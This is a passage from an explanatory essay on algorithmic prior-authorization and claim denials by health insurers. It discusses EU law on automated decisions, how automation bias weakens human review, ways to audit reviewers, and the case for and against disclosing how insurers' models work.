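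Europe's data protection law limits decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the law might still apply to an insurer that has an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

### How much a human signature protects patients

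Requiring a person to approve refusals prevents some harm. A reviewer can notice that the software has confused two patients or missed a recent fall. A physician who approves refusals carelessly could also lose their licence. The cost of each review discourages insurers from refusing thousands of cheap services.

Requiring a doctor to decide each claim protects patients only if the doctor has time to review it. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, so a law that required a doctor's decision without specifying what the doctor must read might not have changed much.

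Reviewers who take their time can still defer to software. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies of decision-support systems and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82.3 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. Reading a mammogram differs from deciding on coverage, but insurers' reviewers have another reason to defer if their managers measure how often they depart from the software's forecast.

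A regulator could test whether reviewers check the software's recommendations by secretly adding cases with wrong recommendations to their normal work and counting how many they catch. The rate at which reviewers overrule the software is less informative, because a low rate could mean either that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking it.

Even careful, independent reviewers would be a weak defence against bias in how software chooses among defensible options. As in the eviCore example, a physician could honestly sign every refusal, because the bias would lie in which requests the software sent her. Human review can catch a decision that no competent clinician would make, but someone has to examine the decisions together to find out whose interests they serve.

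### The case against wider disclosure

Institutions have reasonable objections to opening their systems. A vendor that has spent years building a model doesn't want competitors to copy it. UnitedHealth told the court that releasing naviHealth's older records would expose information about other insurers and their patients.

Publishing a threshold could also help dishonest billers. If a clinic knew that a request scoring 80 got automatic approval, it could experiment with wording until its requests reached that score. Doctors in the WISeR states may already have learned to write requests that get approved, which would help explain why the pilot's effect on back injections faded. Some of them may have learned to document genuine need, but an insurer can't always tell the difference.

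Disclosure costs money too, and members may eventually pay for it through premiums. Before the March order, UnitedHealth had collected more than 50,000 documents from 16 people's files and other sources, narrowed them to 37,749 for review, and produced nearly 55,000 pages. A small insurer or a rural hospital would struggle with a request of that size.

These objections are much stronger against publishing source code or fraud-detection rules than against stating a system's objective. An insurer could disclose on one page what its model predicts, how the insurer pays the vendor, and whether it judges staff by the model's forecasts. A clinic could not use that information to work out how to word a request. CMS already publishes the formula for paying WISeR's vendors.

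Regulators can examine in confidence more sensitive details, such as thresholds and operators' instructions. The EU's highest court took a similar approach in a 2025 credit-scoring case. It held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see.

Confidential inspection works only if the regulator examines the records and acts on what it finds. CMS had the WISeR vendors' contracts and status reports from the beginning, and it confronted several vendors about their performance. But patients and their doctors couldn't read those records until EFF sued to obtain them.
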